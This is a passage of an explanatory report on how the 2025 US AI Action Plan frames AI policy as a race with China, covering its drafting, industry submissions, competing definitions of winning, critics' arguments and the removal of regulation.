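# The race with China in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

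## What the AI Action Plan is and how it was written

*America's AI Action Plan* is a list of recommendations to US federal agencies on artificial intelligence. The White House published it on 23 July 2025 under the banner "Winning the Race". It covers subjects including state AI laws, electricity supply, chip exports, the testing of AI models and biosecurity, and was the fullest statement of AI policy from Donald Trump's second administration up to then. The plan is not legally binding.

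### From executive order to public comments

The plan originated in Executive Order 14179, which Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2025. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies of the executive branch. This one replaced Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, which Trump had revoked on 20 January, the first day of his new term. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave three officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so, and directed agencies to suspend or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way.

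So Trump had set the goal before his staff had worked out the policy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw the 180 days as a way to gain time. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was clearer about what the administration wanted to abandon. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of a think-tank event, he said that fear had driven almost all of the Biden team's decisions on AI and complained of arbitrary limits on testing models before release.

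On 6 February 2025, OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain, and it accepted responses until 15 March. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that collected the responses, counted 10,068. The IAPP estimates that about 755 came from organizations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried that AI companies were training their models on copyrighted work.

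The plan does not mention copyright, though Trump argued in his launch speech that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. The plan also leaves out a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, both of which many organizations had asked for. The number of requests for a measure evidently had little effect on whether it was included. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving government, that a small share of the comments had been extremely useful to him, including some very specific ones on power for data centers. He also enjoyed hearing from dairy farmers, though he never found enough firm ideas for a section on agriculture.

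### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

Three of the organizations that replied build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March. A week later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent a letter, and Google submitted its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025).

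Many of their requests concerned export controls and preemption. Export controls require a company to get a government license before it sells certain goods or technology abroad. Preemption is when federal law or action overrides state law on the same subject. They also had views on the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department that the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The table lists the requests beside the plan's recommendations. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the recommendations by agency.

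| Subject | OpenAI (Lehane) | Google | Anthropic | The plan (Akin) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State AI laws | Preemption for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Preemption of state laws on frontier models | No request | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding |
| Chip export controls | Keep Biden's three tiers of countries, with more countries in the top tier | Lighter burdens on US cloud companies, better-funded enforcement | Tighter limits, better-funded enforcement | Stronger enforcement, new controls on sub-systems for chipmaking |
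| Sales to friendly countries | Diplomacy to win market share | Diplomacy to promote exports and fight foreign barriers | No request | Export packages of hardware, models and software |
| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | Protect training as fair use | No request | Nothing |
| Energy | New transmission lines, zones with faster permits | Permit and transmission reform | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, a stronger grid |
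| Model testing | Voluntary, through one federal "front door" | Voluntary federal evaluations of major risks | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build up federal testing | CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with developers |
| Government use of AI | Faster security approval and purchasing | Faster security approval and purchasing | AI in every federal workflow that handles text, images, audio or video | Shared purchasing tools, access and training for staff |

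OpenAI relied most heavily on competition with China to make its case. Lehane tied nearly every request to a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He argued that state AI laws would help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He made a similar argument about copyright, saying that Chinese developers will train on whatever data they can get, so if American companies lose the protection of fair use, the doctrine in US law that allows some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". Taken at face value, that reasoning would excuse American companies from any rule that China does not enforce on its own companies.

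Google wanted much the same as OpenAI on state laws and copyright but barely mentioned China. It described a global competition and said America's lead was "not assured", but it named China only in a passage about patents, where it noted that US patent grants to Chinese holders had grown by over 30% in a year. It argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down. The two competitors had the same commercial interest and made much the same requests, but only OpenAI relied on the China argument, which suggests that it did so at least partly because it expected the argument to appeal to the administration.

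Anthropic used competition with China to argue for more rules. It asked the administration to extend export controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China that the controls did not then cover. It wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for a lower limit on the orders that many countries could place without review, which was then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

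Anthropic based its case for government testing partly on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released early in 2025. Anthropic had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It also reported worrying progress in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet at supporting parts of biological weapons work, and said that if evidence of critical risks emerged, the government should require developers like itself to run tests.

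The plan most fully adopted the requests that all three companies shared, on energy, government purchasing and model testing. It included only a weak form of preemption. Full preemption requires an act of Congress, as Lehane conceded in a footnote, and the drafters kept to what agencies could do without one. Anthropic lost on the H20. A week after the launch, Greg Allen of CSIS asked Kratsios about the administration's recent decision to let exports of the chip proceed.

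None of this shows that anything in the plan came from a company's letter. Just Security found that energy, preemption and export controls were common themes in submissions from think tanks and trade groups too. Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of his research before he joined the White House.

### Drafting and launch

The three officials who had to submit the plan to Trump also signed its introduction. They were Kratsios; David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting as national security adviser. Ball did most of the writing. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball* calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter". He joined OSTP in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, about a month after the comment period closed. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C.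 to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) instead credits Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who also advised the White House. Both accounts can be true, since senior officials rarely write their own documents.

Ball told Statecraft that when agencies send in conflicting edits, whoever "holds the pen" decides between them, and that he held it for most of the drafting. By his account, the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April. Getting agencies to agree to it, a step known in Washington as clearance, took the next two and a half months.

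Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, so there were roughly 20 to 40 small parallel negotiations instead of one large one. He also had AI models play the agencies beforehand to see what they might object to. Other White House offices had the full text about a month ahead. Agencies saw it only at the last minute, and even then he asked them to approve only their own parts. This kept the plan short and hard to leak, but it also gave few people outside the White House much chance to point out where one part of the plan conflicted with another. The main exception was the Commerce Department, which saw nearly all of the plan because so many recommendations involved it.

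Ball left on 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan was published. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* later reported his announcement that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team advising its leadership on frontier AI policy.

The launch event, "Winning the AI Race", was a live podcast held in Washington's Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. Its hosts were *All-In*, a show that Sacks co-hosts, and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Jacob Helberg, a co-founder of Hill and Valley, was then the administration's nominee for a senior economic post at the State Department. Goldman lists Vice President JD Vance among the guests, along with the chief executives of Nvidia and AMD, two chipmakers with a large stake in export controls. Trump spoke late in the afternoon.

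### Three pillars and three orders

The plan has thirty headings, which the White House sorted into three "pillars". Each heading has a paragraph or two of reasoning, followed by a list of recommended actions, most of them assigned to a named agency.

Half the headings fall under the first pillar, "Accelerate AI Innovation". It starts with removing regulation, then covers ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, worker training, scientific research, and the use of AI by civilian agencies and the military. It also includes support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, and research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

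The second pillar, "Build American AI Infrastructure", has eight headings, on permits for data centers and chip factories, the electricity grid, skilled trades and cybersecurity. The third, "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security", has seven. The first is about selling allies the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centers, models, applications and standards that a country needs to use AI. The other six cover Chinese influence in international bodies, export controls, the testing of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity. Only one of the thirty headings in the plan's contents list mentions China.

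On the same day, Trump issued three executive orders: "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" and "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack".

### Why a recommendation binds nobody

The IAPP explains that the orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of the president's powers, while the plan is advice. Ball called the plan a "should" document, with no "shalls" in it. OSTP controls no budget and cannot command other agencies. Those agencies can use only the powers and money that Congress has given them, and the plan does not add to either.

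The recommendation on state AI laws did not take money from any state when the White House published it. The Office of Management and Budget first has to take it up with the agencies that run AI funding programs. Before an agency can turn down an application or shrink a grant, it then has to decide whether the law behind its program lets it consider a state's AI rules. Another recommendation concerns old settlements between companies and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. The commission may need to go to court to change them.

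An order shortens this chain because it can set deadlines. Trump's export order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program. Ball told Statecraft that progress on everything else depends on whether enough people in the White House keep caring. When an agency stalls and persuasion fails, the remedy is a call to the chief of staff. He also noticed agencies citing the plan to support projects it never mentions, so it had some influence despite having no legal force.

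### Progress after one year

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months. The fullest public review of whether they did is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It describes progress as of 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan was published.

| Status | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Completed | 7 |
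| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

The White House puts the number of actions in the plan at "over 90", as reported by the law firm Katten, while Akin puts it at "over 100". The difference probably comes from how they split the plan's bullet points. For instance, the plan's single bullet on the Federal Trade Commission covers both the agency's past investigations and its past orders, which Akin lists separately.

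The Wilson Center counts only what outsiders can confirm, so some of the 33 unverifiable items may be under way out of public view, especially in national security. It counts an item as "completed" once an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as a guidance document or a new program, whether or not anything has changed as a result. By that measure, agencies did best where the plan required only a document. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, set up its AI purchasing tools, but federal auditors found that it was not systematically collecting lessons from its own AI purchases. The plan also proposed a financial market in computing power, where a startup could buy capacity without a long contract, but no such federal market had resulted. Despite the work on permits and sites, the Wilson Center found no completed data center or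 delivered electricity that it could credit to the plan.

### Hawks, accelerationists and safety advocates

Three camps recur in the arguments over the plan.

The top priority of China hawks in both parties is to deny China advanced technology. One of them, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, objected in July 2025 to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

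Accelerationists want companies to build and spread AI as fast as possible, with few AI-specific rules. Sacks is the obvious example, and Vance expressed the same view at the launch when he warned against regulating "ourselves to death".

Safety advocates prioritize preventing catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over it. One of the best known is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, which Anthropic cited in its submission.

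Many people fit none of these camps, or more than one. Anthropic made requests on chips that a hawk might make and requests on testing that a safety advocate might make. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power so that American companies could keep building. Kratsios spent much of the first Trump administration urging foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and now wants every country to run on American AI. The thousands of people who wrote in about copyright cared about an issue that doesn't divide the three camps.

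## The plan's argument that the United States is in a race

The plan's introduction is less than two pages long, and its first sentence puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In those pages the White House gave its general case for the recommendations that follow. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards.
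2. Whoever sets the standards will gain broad economic and military benefits.
3. Unnecessary rules slow down the private companies that make the ecosystem grow.
4. So the government should remove those rules.

This is a race argument: it uses the need to beat rivals in AI as a reason for a policy.

The first two steps share a single sentence in the original, so it is unclear whether the benefits come from setting standards or from being the largest. The difference matters because a country could build an enormous AI industry at home without getting anyone else to adopt its technology. The White House also left "ecosystem" undefined. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Sacks listed three elements of winning: out-innovating the competition, building the most AI infrastructure and developing the biggest AI ecosystem. The list roughly matches the plan's three pillars. Since he listed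 the ecosystem separately from innovation and infrastructure, he presumably meant everyone who builds on American technology or uses it, at home and abroad.

The White House supported the third step with only one quotation, from a speech that Vance gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he predicted that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The introduction includes no example of a rule that had slowed an American AI company.

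The conclusion is more modest than it sounds, since almost nobody defends unnecessary rules. People disagree about which rules are unnecessary, and the plan gives no way to identify them. The fact that a rule slows AI companies down would justify removing it only if staying ahead were worth more than whatever the rule protects, and the White House did not argue that it is. The introduction even adds to the government's work, ending with a commitment to stop people from misusing or stealing advanced AI and to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

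### How often the plan names China

When Americans talk about an AI race they usually mean a race with China, but the drafters rarely wrote that down. These are the counts for the whole document, leaving out the contents list:

| Term | Uses | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Chinese | 5 | Censorship in Chinese models (2), international bodies (2), energy (1) |
| Adversary, adversaries | 14 | Export controls (5), model testing (3), permits for data centers (2), four other passages (1 each) |
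| Rivals | 3 | Exports to allies (2), chip manufacturing (1) |
| Competitors | 3 | Opening quotation from Trump, introduction, military use of AI |

The plan does not mention China in its introduction or in any of its three sections on export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's letter to the drafters. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* describes "overt references to China as an adversary" in the plan, but the drafters never applied that word to China by name. The plan mentions the race less after the introduction, and the phrase "AI race" appears only once more, in the section on the electricity grid.

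Energy is also the only subject on which the plan describes China as ahead. The White House wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution think tank, gave a House committee supporting figures in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, Chan said, and in four years it had added as much as the entire US grid. About 80% of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, neither of which the plan mentions.

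Anyone in Washington would have understood that the main adversary was China. But because the plan rarely names China, it was easier to reconcile with Trump's later decision to sell the country advanced chips.

### Two meanings of "winning"

Sacks measured victory by market share. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he said at a panel in Pittsburgh in July 2025 that if American companies had, say, 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won". If Huawei had 80%, he said, "we did something very, very wrong". In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, he also counts it as winning if American technology makes up 80% of the world's compute, the computing power that AI needs.

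Other officials agreed with him. Krishnan told an interviewer that "the metric is market share", though Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that calculating the share is a major complication. In the White House's launch release (2025), Rubio said the plan would ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". They all took a market-share view of the race, in which the United States wins if most of the world runs on American chips, models and software.

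Biden's officials had leaned toward a capability-lead view, in which the United States wins if its best AI systems stay well ahead of China's. According to Transformer, key members of that administration worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can. They thought it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. If so, it made sense to slow China down by withholding chips.

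Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That judgment looks weaker in hindsight. In June 2026 R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser to Barack Obama, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026) that one could argue a form of AGI had already arrived.

The plan accommodates both views. Its first pillar begins, "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The third combines exports to allies with controls meant to keep advanced chips from adversaries. Sales to friendly countries cause less conflict between the two views than sales to China do. In May 2025, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

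Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to buy 100,000 advanced American chips. Someone who cares about market share has good reasons to approve the sale. It may take an order away from Huawei, it brings an American company revenue to spend on research, and it keeps Chinese programmers writing software for American hardware. But the chips would also help Chinese developers, who are short of compute, train better models, so someone who cares about the capability lead should refuse.

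The two sides would even count the chip sale as a gain for different countries. Sacks measured the share of the world's compute that is American technology, so the sale raises the American share. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, instead measures who controls the compute, and puts American companies at roughly 70% and Chinese companies at around 10%. By that measure, the sale raises China's share.

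How much a chip sale to China reduces the US lead depends largely on what the buyer would have done otherwise. The loss is small if the buyer would have bought equally powerful chips from Huawei, and larger if it would have gone without. Chan's testimony suggests that many buyers would go without for now, because Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines and struggle to produce enough advanced chips. But refusing to sell also gives up market share. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had taken nearly 41% of it.

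Sacks did not stick to one answer. In June 2025 he told Fox Business, in *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, that "restricting China makes sense" and that the aim should be to win the rest of the world. Yet he has also argued, according to Transformer, that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. He told critics who wanted a harder line on Beijing, "I consider myself to be a China hawk", in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). That claim is at least coherent if the race is for market share, since taking customers from Huawei hurts China, but most hawks want to deny China the technology.

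### Where the race story came from

The idea of an AI race is older than the Trump administration's plan. Hine and Floridi's *Winning the AI Race?* (2025) presents the plan as continuing a leadership strategy that several administrations had followed. In their view, what the plan added was bringing culture-war issues, such as "ideologically neutral" AI, into federal policy.

Transformer dates American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace, The New Yorker reported. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg,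 testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that the US would fall behind Chinese competitors if senators restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition.

Defense contractors wanted money more than deregulation. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

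Some of the same people helped shape export controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Biden imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer connects these controls to the commission through its alumni and a network of researchers who later took White House posts.

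By 2024 opponents of AI regulation were citing the race with China as a reason to reject particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Krishnan had been a partner, funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

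This is good evidence that companies promoted the race story and used it to support what they already wanted. Scale AI used it to seek contracts, Meta to resist regulation, and Anthropic to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia claimed that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. It is much weaker evidence that the companies invented the rivalry, because China did publish its 2017 plan, and people with money at stake can still believe what they say. Transformer is not neutral either. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

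### China's own plan and the fight over international bodies

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The Chinese plan has thirteen points and describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". It does not mention the United States or a race. It treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and supports the work of established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards. It also offers developing countries help with infrastructure and training, and proposes a system for testing AI for risks.

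Much of this would also suit China. The conference called on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and American export controls would be an obvious example. It promoted cross-border open-source communities at a time when Chinese companies were giving away some of the strongest open-weight models. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that, despite the difference in tone, the two governments had settled on much the same program: speed up the use of AI at home, promote exports and open models abroad, and manage risks without holding back development. It also cautions that the Chinese document shows where policy was heading more than it gives instructions. The American plan has much more detail about which agency should do what.

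In the American plan's section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House made three complaints, only the last of which is about China. It objected that too many international efforts had favored burdensome regulation, had promoted vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The bodies it listed include the G7 and the OECD, and China belongs to neither, so some of the governments whose rules bothered the White House were American allies. The section's one recommendation is for the State and Commerce departments to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

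China has since helped to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founding members. President Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference the next day with a speech that presented open-source AI as a "rare historic opportunity".

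The United States is not among the founders. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) sees the beginnings of an American answer in a statement supporting pro-innovation policy, which G20 ministers issued on 2 September 2026. American officials got language they liked from an existing international forum, which is roughly what the plan recommended. But China's representatives joined the consensus too, so it is hard to see the statement as a counterweight to China.

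### Whether there is one race

The argument against a single race begins with China's apparent goals. Chan told Hass that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". By his account, they take AI very seriously but care more about using it across the economy than about reaching AGI first. In his testimony, he described several races within China: to make models more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into robots, cars and factories. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

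Official Chinese documents fit this description. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan for using AI throughout the economy, which ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compares with the American one. The Chinese plan sets targets of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not mention the military, and it mentions national security once, compared with 24 times in the American plan. Transformer adds that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Public documents are limited evidence of what a government intends. ChinaTalk thinks that the Chinese armed forces almost certainly have plans for AI that the State Council chose to leave out.

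Spending also suggests that Chinese companies are not racing to AGI. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, according to Chan, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But some of that difference comes from China's shortage of chips and capital, so it doesn't prove that Chinese companies would stay out of a race to AGI if they had more of both.

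Even if both countries want to dominate, they may not be able to. In Foreign Affairs, Kahl predicts an "asymmetric" division in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and one to shape the global technology ecosystem. A country could easily win one and lose another. Hine and Floridi add that the two countries depend on each other for materials and parts, especially rare earths and semiconductors, so they may have to keep cooperating however hostile their language becomes.

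The strongest reply to the critics is that the United States and China are competing for market share, whether or not they are racing to AGI. Just Security concludes from the two countries' action plans that both are knowingly competing for global market share and influence over standards. If so, China's focus on adoption should not reassure the White House, because it means China is competing for the same market share that Sacks said he wanted to win. The evidence that China is not rushing toward AGI weakens the view that the race is for a lead in capability, but it has almost no bearing on the view that the race is for market share.

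Several of the critics accept much of this. Edelman thinks the race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he sees it largely as a justification that politicians add to policies afterwards. Chan told Congress that the United States must keep its edge in frontier models and should continue using export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, treats the rivalry as a fact. He criticizes Washington for long assuming that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and says Washington still needs "a clear definition of success".

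The United States and China are competing, including over customers and standards, as the plan's introduction describes. But the evidence does not support the idea that there is a single prize for one country to win.

### How far ahead the United States is

In a clip that Hass played in June 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". In another, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "trailing substantially". A month later, a Chinese developer released Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat American frontier models on several benchmarks. It was also the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, a platform that evaluates AI models. Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI czar, called it "concerning" and said that it scored "at or near the frontier" elsewhere.

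Estimates of how many months the United States leads by vary widely. Chan said in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". Edelman said in June that the gap was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. By December 2026 the best public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were some months behind.

The estimates differ partly because the gap depends on the task. Kahl wrote in January 2026 that the difference between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal for drafting text, translating documents or writing routine code. In April Chan still saw a clear American lead across most benchmarks, including those for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

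If Kahl's figures are right, American companies control about seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies, but their models are only months ahead. That is a reason to doubt that having more compute will bring dominance, although it also lets American companies serve far more customers.

None of these numbers alone could count against the race argument, because officials can treat a large lead as something to protect and a small one as a reason to hurry.

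### Whether a lead would last

The White House compared the AI race to the space race, which had a clear finish when American astronauts landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI has no such finish. The two law professors think a lead in military AI would bring only a temporary advantage, because rivals would soon copy it. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rivals, destroy their ability to do AI research or threaten them into submission, which few people have in mind when they talk about winning a race.

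Arbel and Tokson's main evidence is how quickly knowledge about AI spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. It kept its methods private, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had run distillation campaigns on its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that an American company that speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

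They also doubt that the country that pulls ahead first could keep its customers. AI products have few network effects, so a model does not become much more useful as more people use it. Customers can switch to a cheaper model fairly easily, which weakens the link between having the largest ecosystem and setting the world's standards.

The link is stronger for hardware. Edelman said America lost the race in 5G mobile networks because of standardization, manufacturing and a lack of investment at the right time, and recalled that national security officials despaired at having to rely on equipment made elsewhere. Arbel and Tokson themselves point out that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. An American lead in chips could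 therefore last much longer than a lead in models.

Self-improving AI is the most serious challenge to their case. If AI can do the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow quickly. They answer that returns usually diminish, that chips and electricity would become the bottleneck, and that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right, but a country might do a great deal with a few months of superiority in cyberattacks or weapons design.

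In its reasoning about model testing, the White House assumes that the American lead is short. It wrote that the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries "will possess in the near future". That is a sensible reason for testing, but it fits badly with the quotation at the front of the plan, in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance.

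### From a race to fewer rules

Sacks treated Kimi K3 as evidence against regulation. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He had made a similar prediction in January 2026 about the prospect of 1,200 different state AI laws, as Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos.

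A benchmark score can show that a Chinese company has caught up, but not why. Chan attributes the progress of Chinese developers to more efficient models, smuggled chips, access to computing power abroad and distillation, among other things. He does not include American AI regulation among the causes. He says the United States lacks energy, strong open models and computing power for university researchers.

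His point about energy gives the plan's third step some support, because slow permits and long waits for grid connections are part of the problem. But the White House used "red tape" for both AI regulation and these rules about construction and power lines. Evidence that construction and power-line rules delay data centers is of very little use in judging whether a safety test delays a model.

China's history may offer better evidence that rules can slow an industry. Just Security writes that several years of crackdowns on technology companies and strict regulation "crippled innovation" there, and that Beijing has since relaxed some of its measures to revive the economy. A government campaign against an entire industry is far more severe than a requirement to test powerful models, but it shows that the argument's third step can be true when the rules are heavy enough.

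Even if a rule slows American companies down, deciding whether to remove it requires comparing the slowdown with what the rule achieves. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object that the race story lets politicians skip the kind of comparison usually made for prescription drugs or coal-fired power plants. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth does compare the two risks, but he gives no evidence for his answer in that passage.

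It is hard to know what China would do if the United States slowed down. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that by July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies were asking Washington to help pace the race. Just Security read the 2025 plans as showing that neither government wanted strong safety measures that its competitor might ignore. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's hurry makes the other feel threatened, so talk of a race can help to create one. There was an example at the Shanghai conference, which Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was attending when the White House published the American plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety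 guardrails.

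## Removing rules: state AI laws, federal regulation and permits

The plan's first recommendations appear under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The White House gave the race as its reason, writing that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the country is to keep its lead in AI, though it did not mention China there. Some of the proposals concern rules that federal agencies wrote and can change, and the rest concern state laws, which no federal agency can repeal.

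### Federal rules and old cases

OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then take the answers to the agencies responsible. It published the request in September 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies' spending and rule-making, was to help them find and repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders the development or use of AI, including guidance documents and agreements between agencies.

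Few federal rules dealt specifically with AI, so most of the obstacles were likely to be older rules for particular industries. A few pages later the White House used health care as its example of a sector slow to adopt AI. It blamed complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". By that account, some hospitals are waiting for rules, so removing rules may not always speed up adoption.

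The plan also calls for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began under Biden, to ensure that none rests on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". A theory of liability is the legal reason for holding a company responsible. In a 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing tool, the FTC argued that it was illegal to supply a service that could generate fake product reviews, whether or not anyone had posted one. That reasoning could apply to many general-purpose tools. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, citing the plan.

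### Pressure on the states

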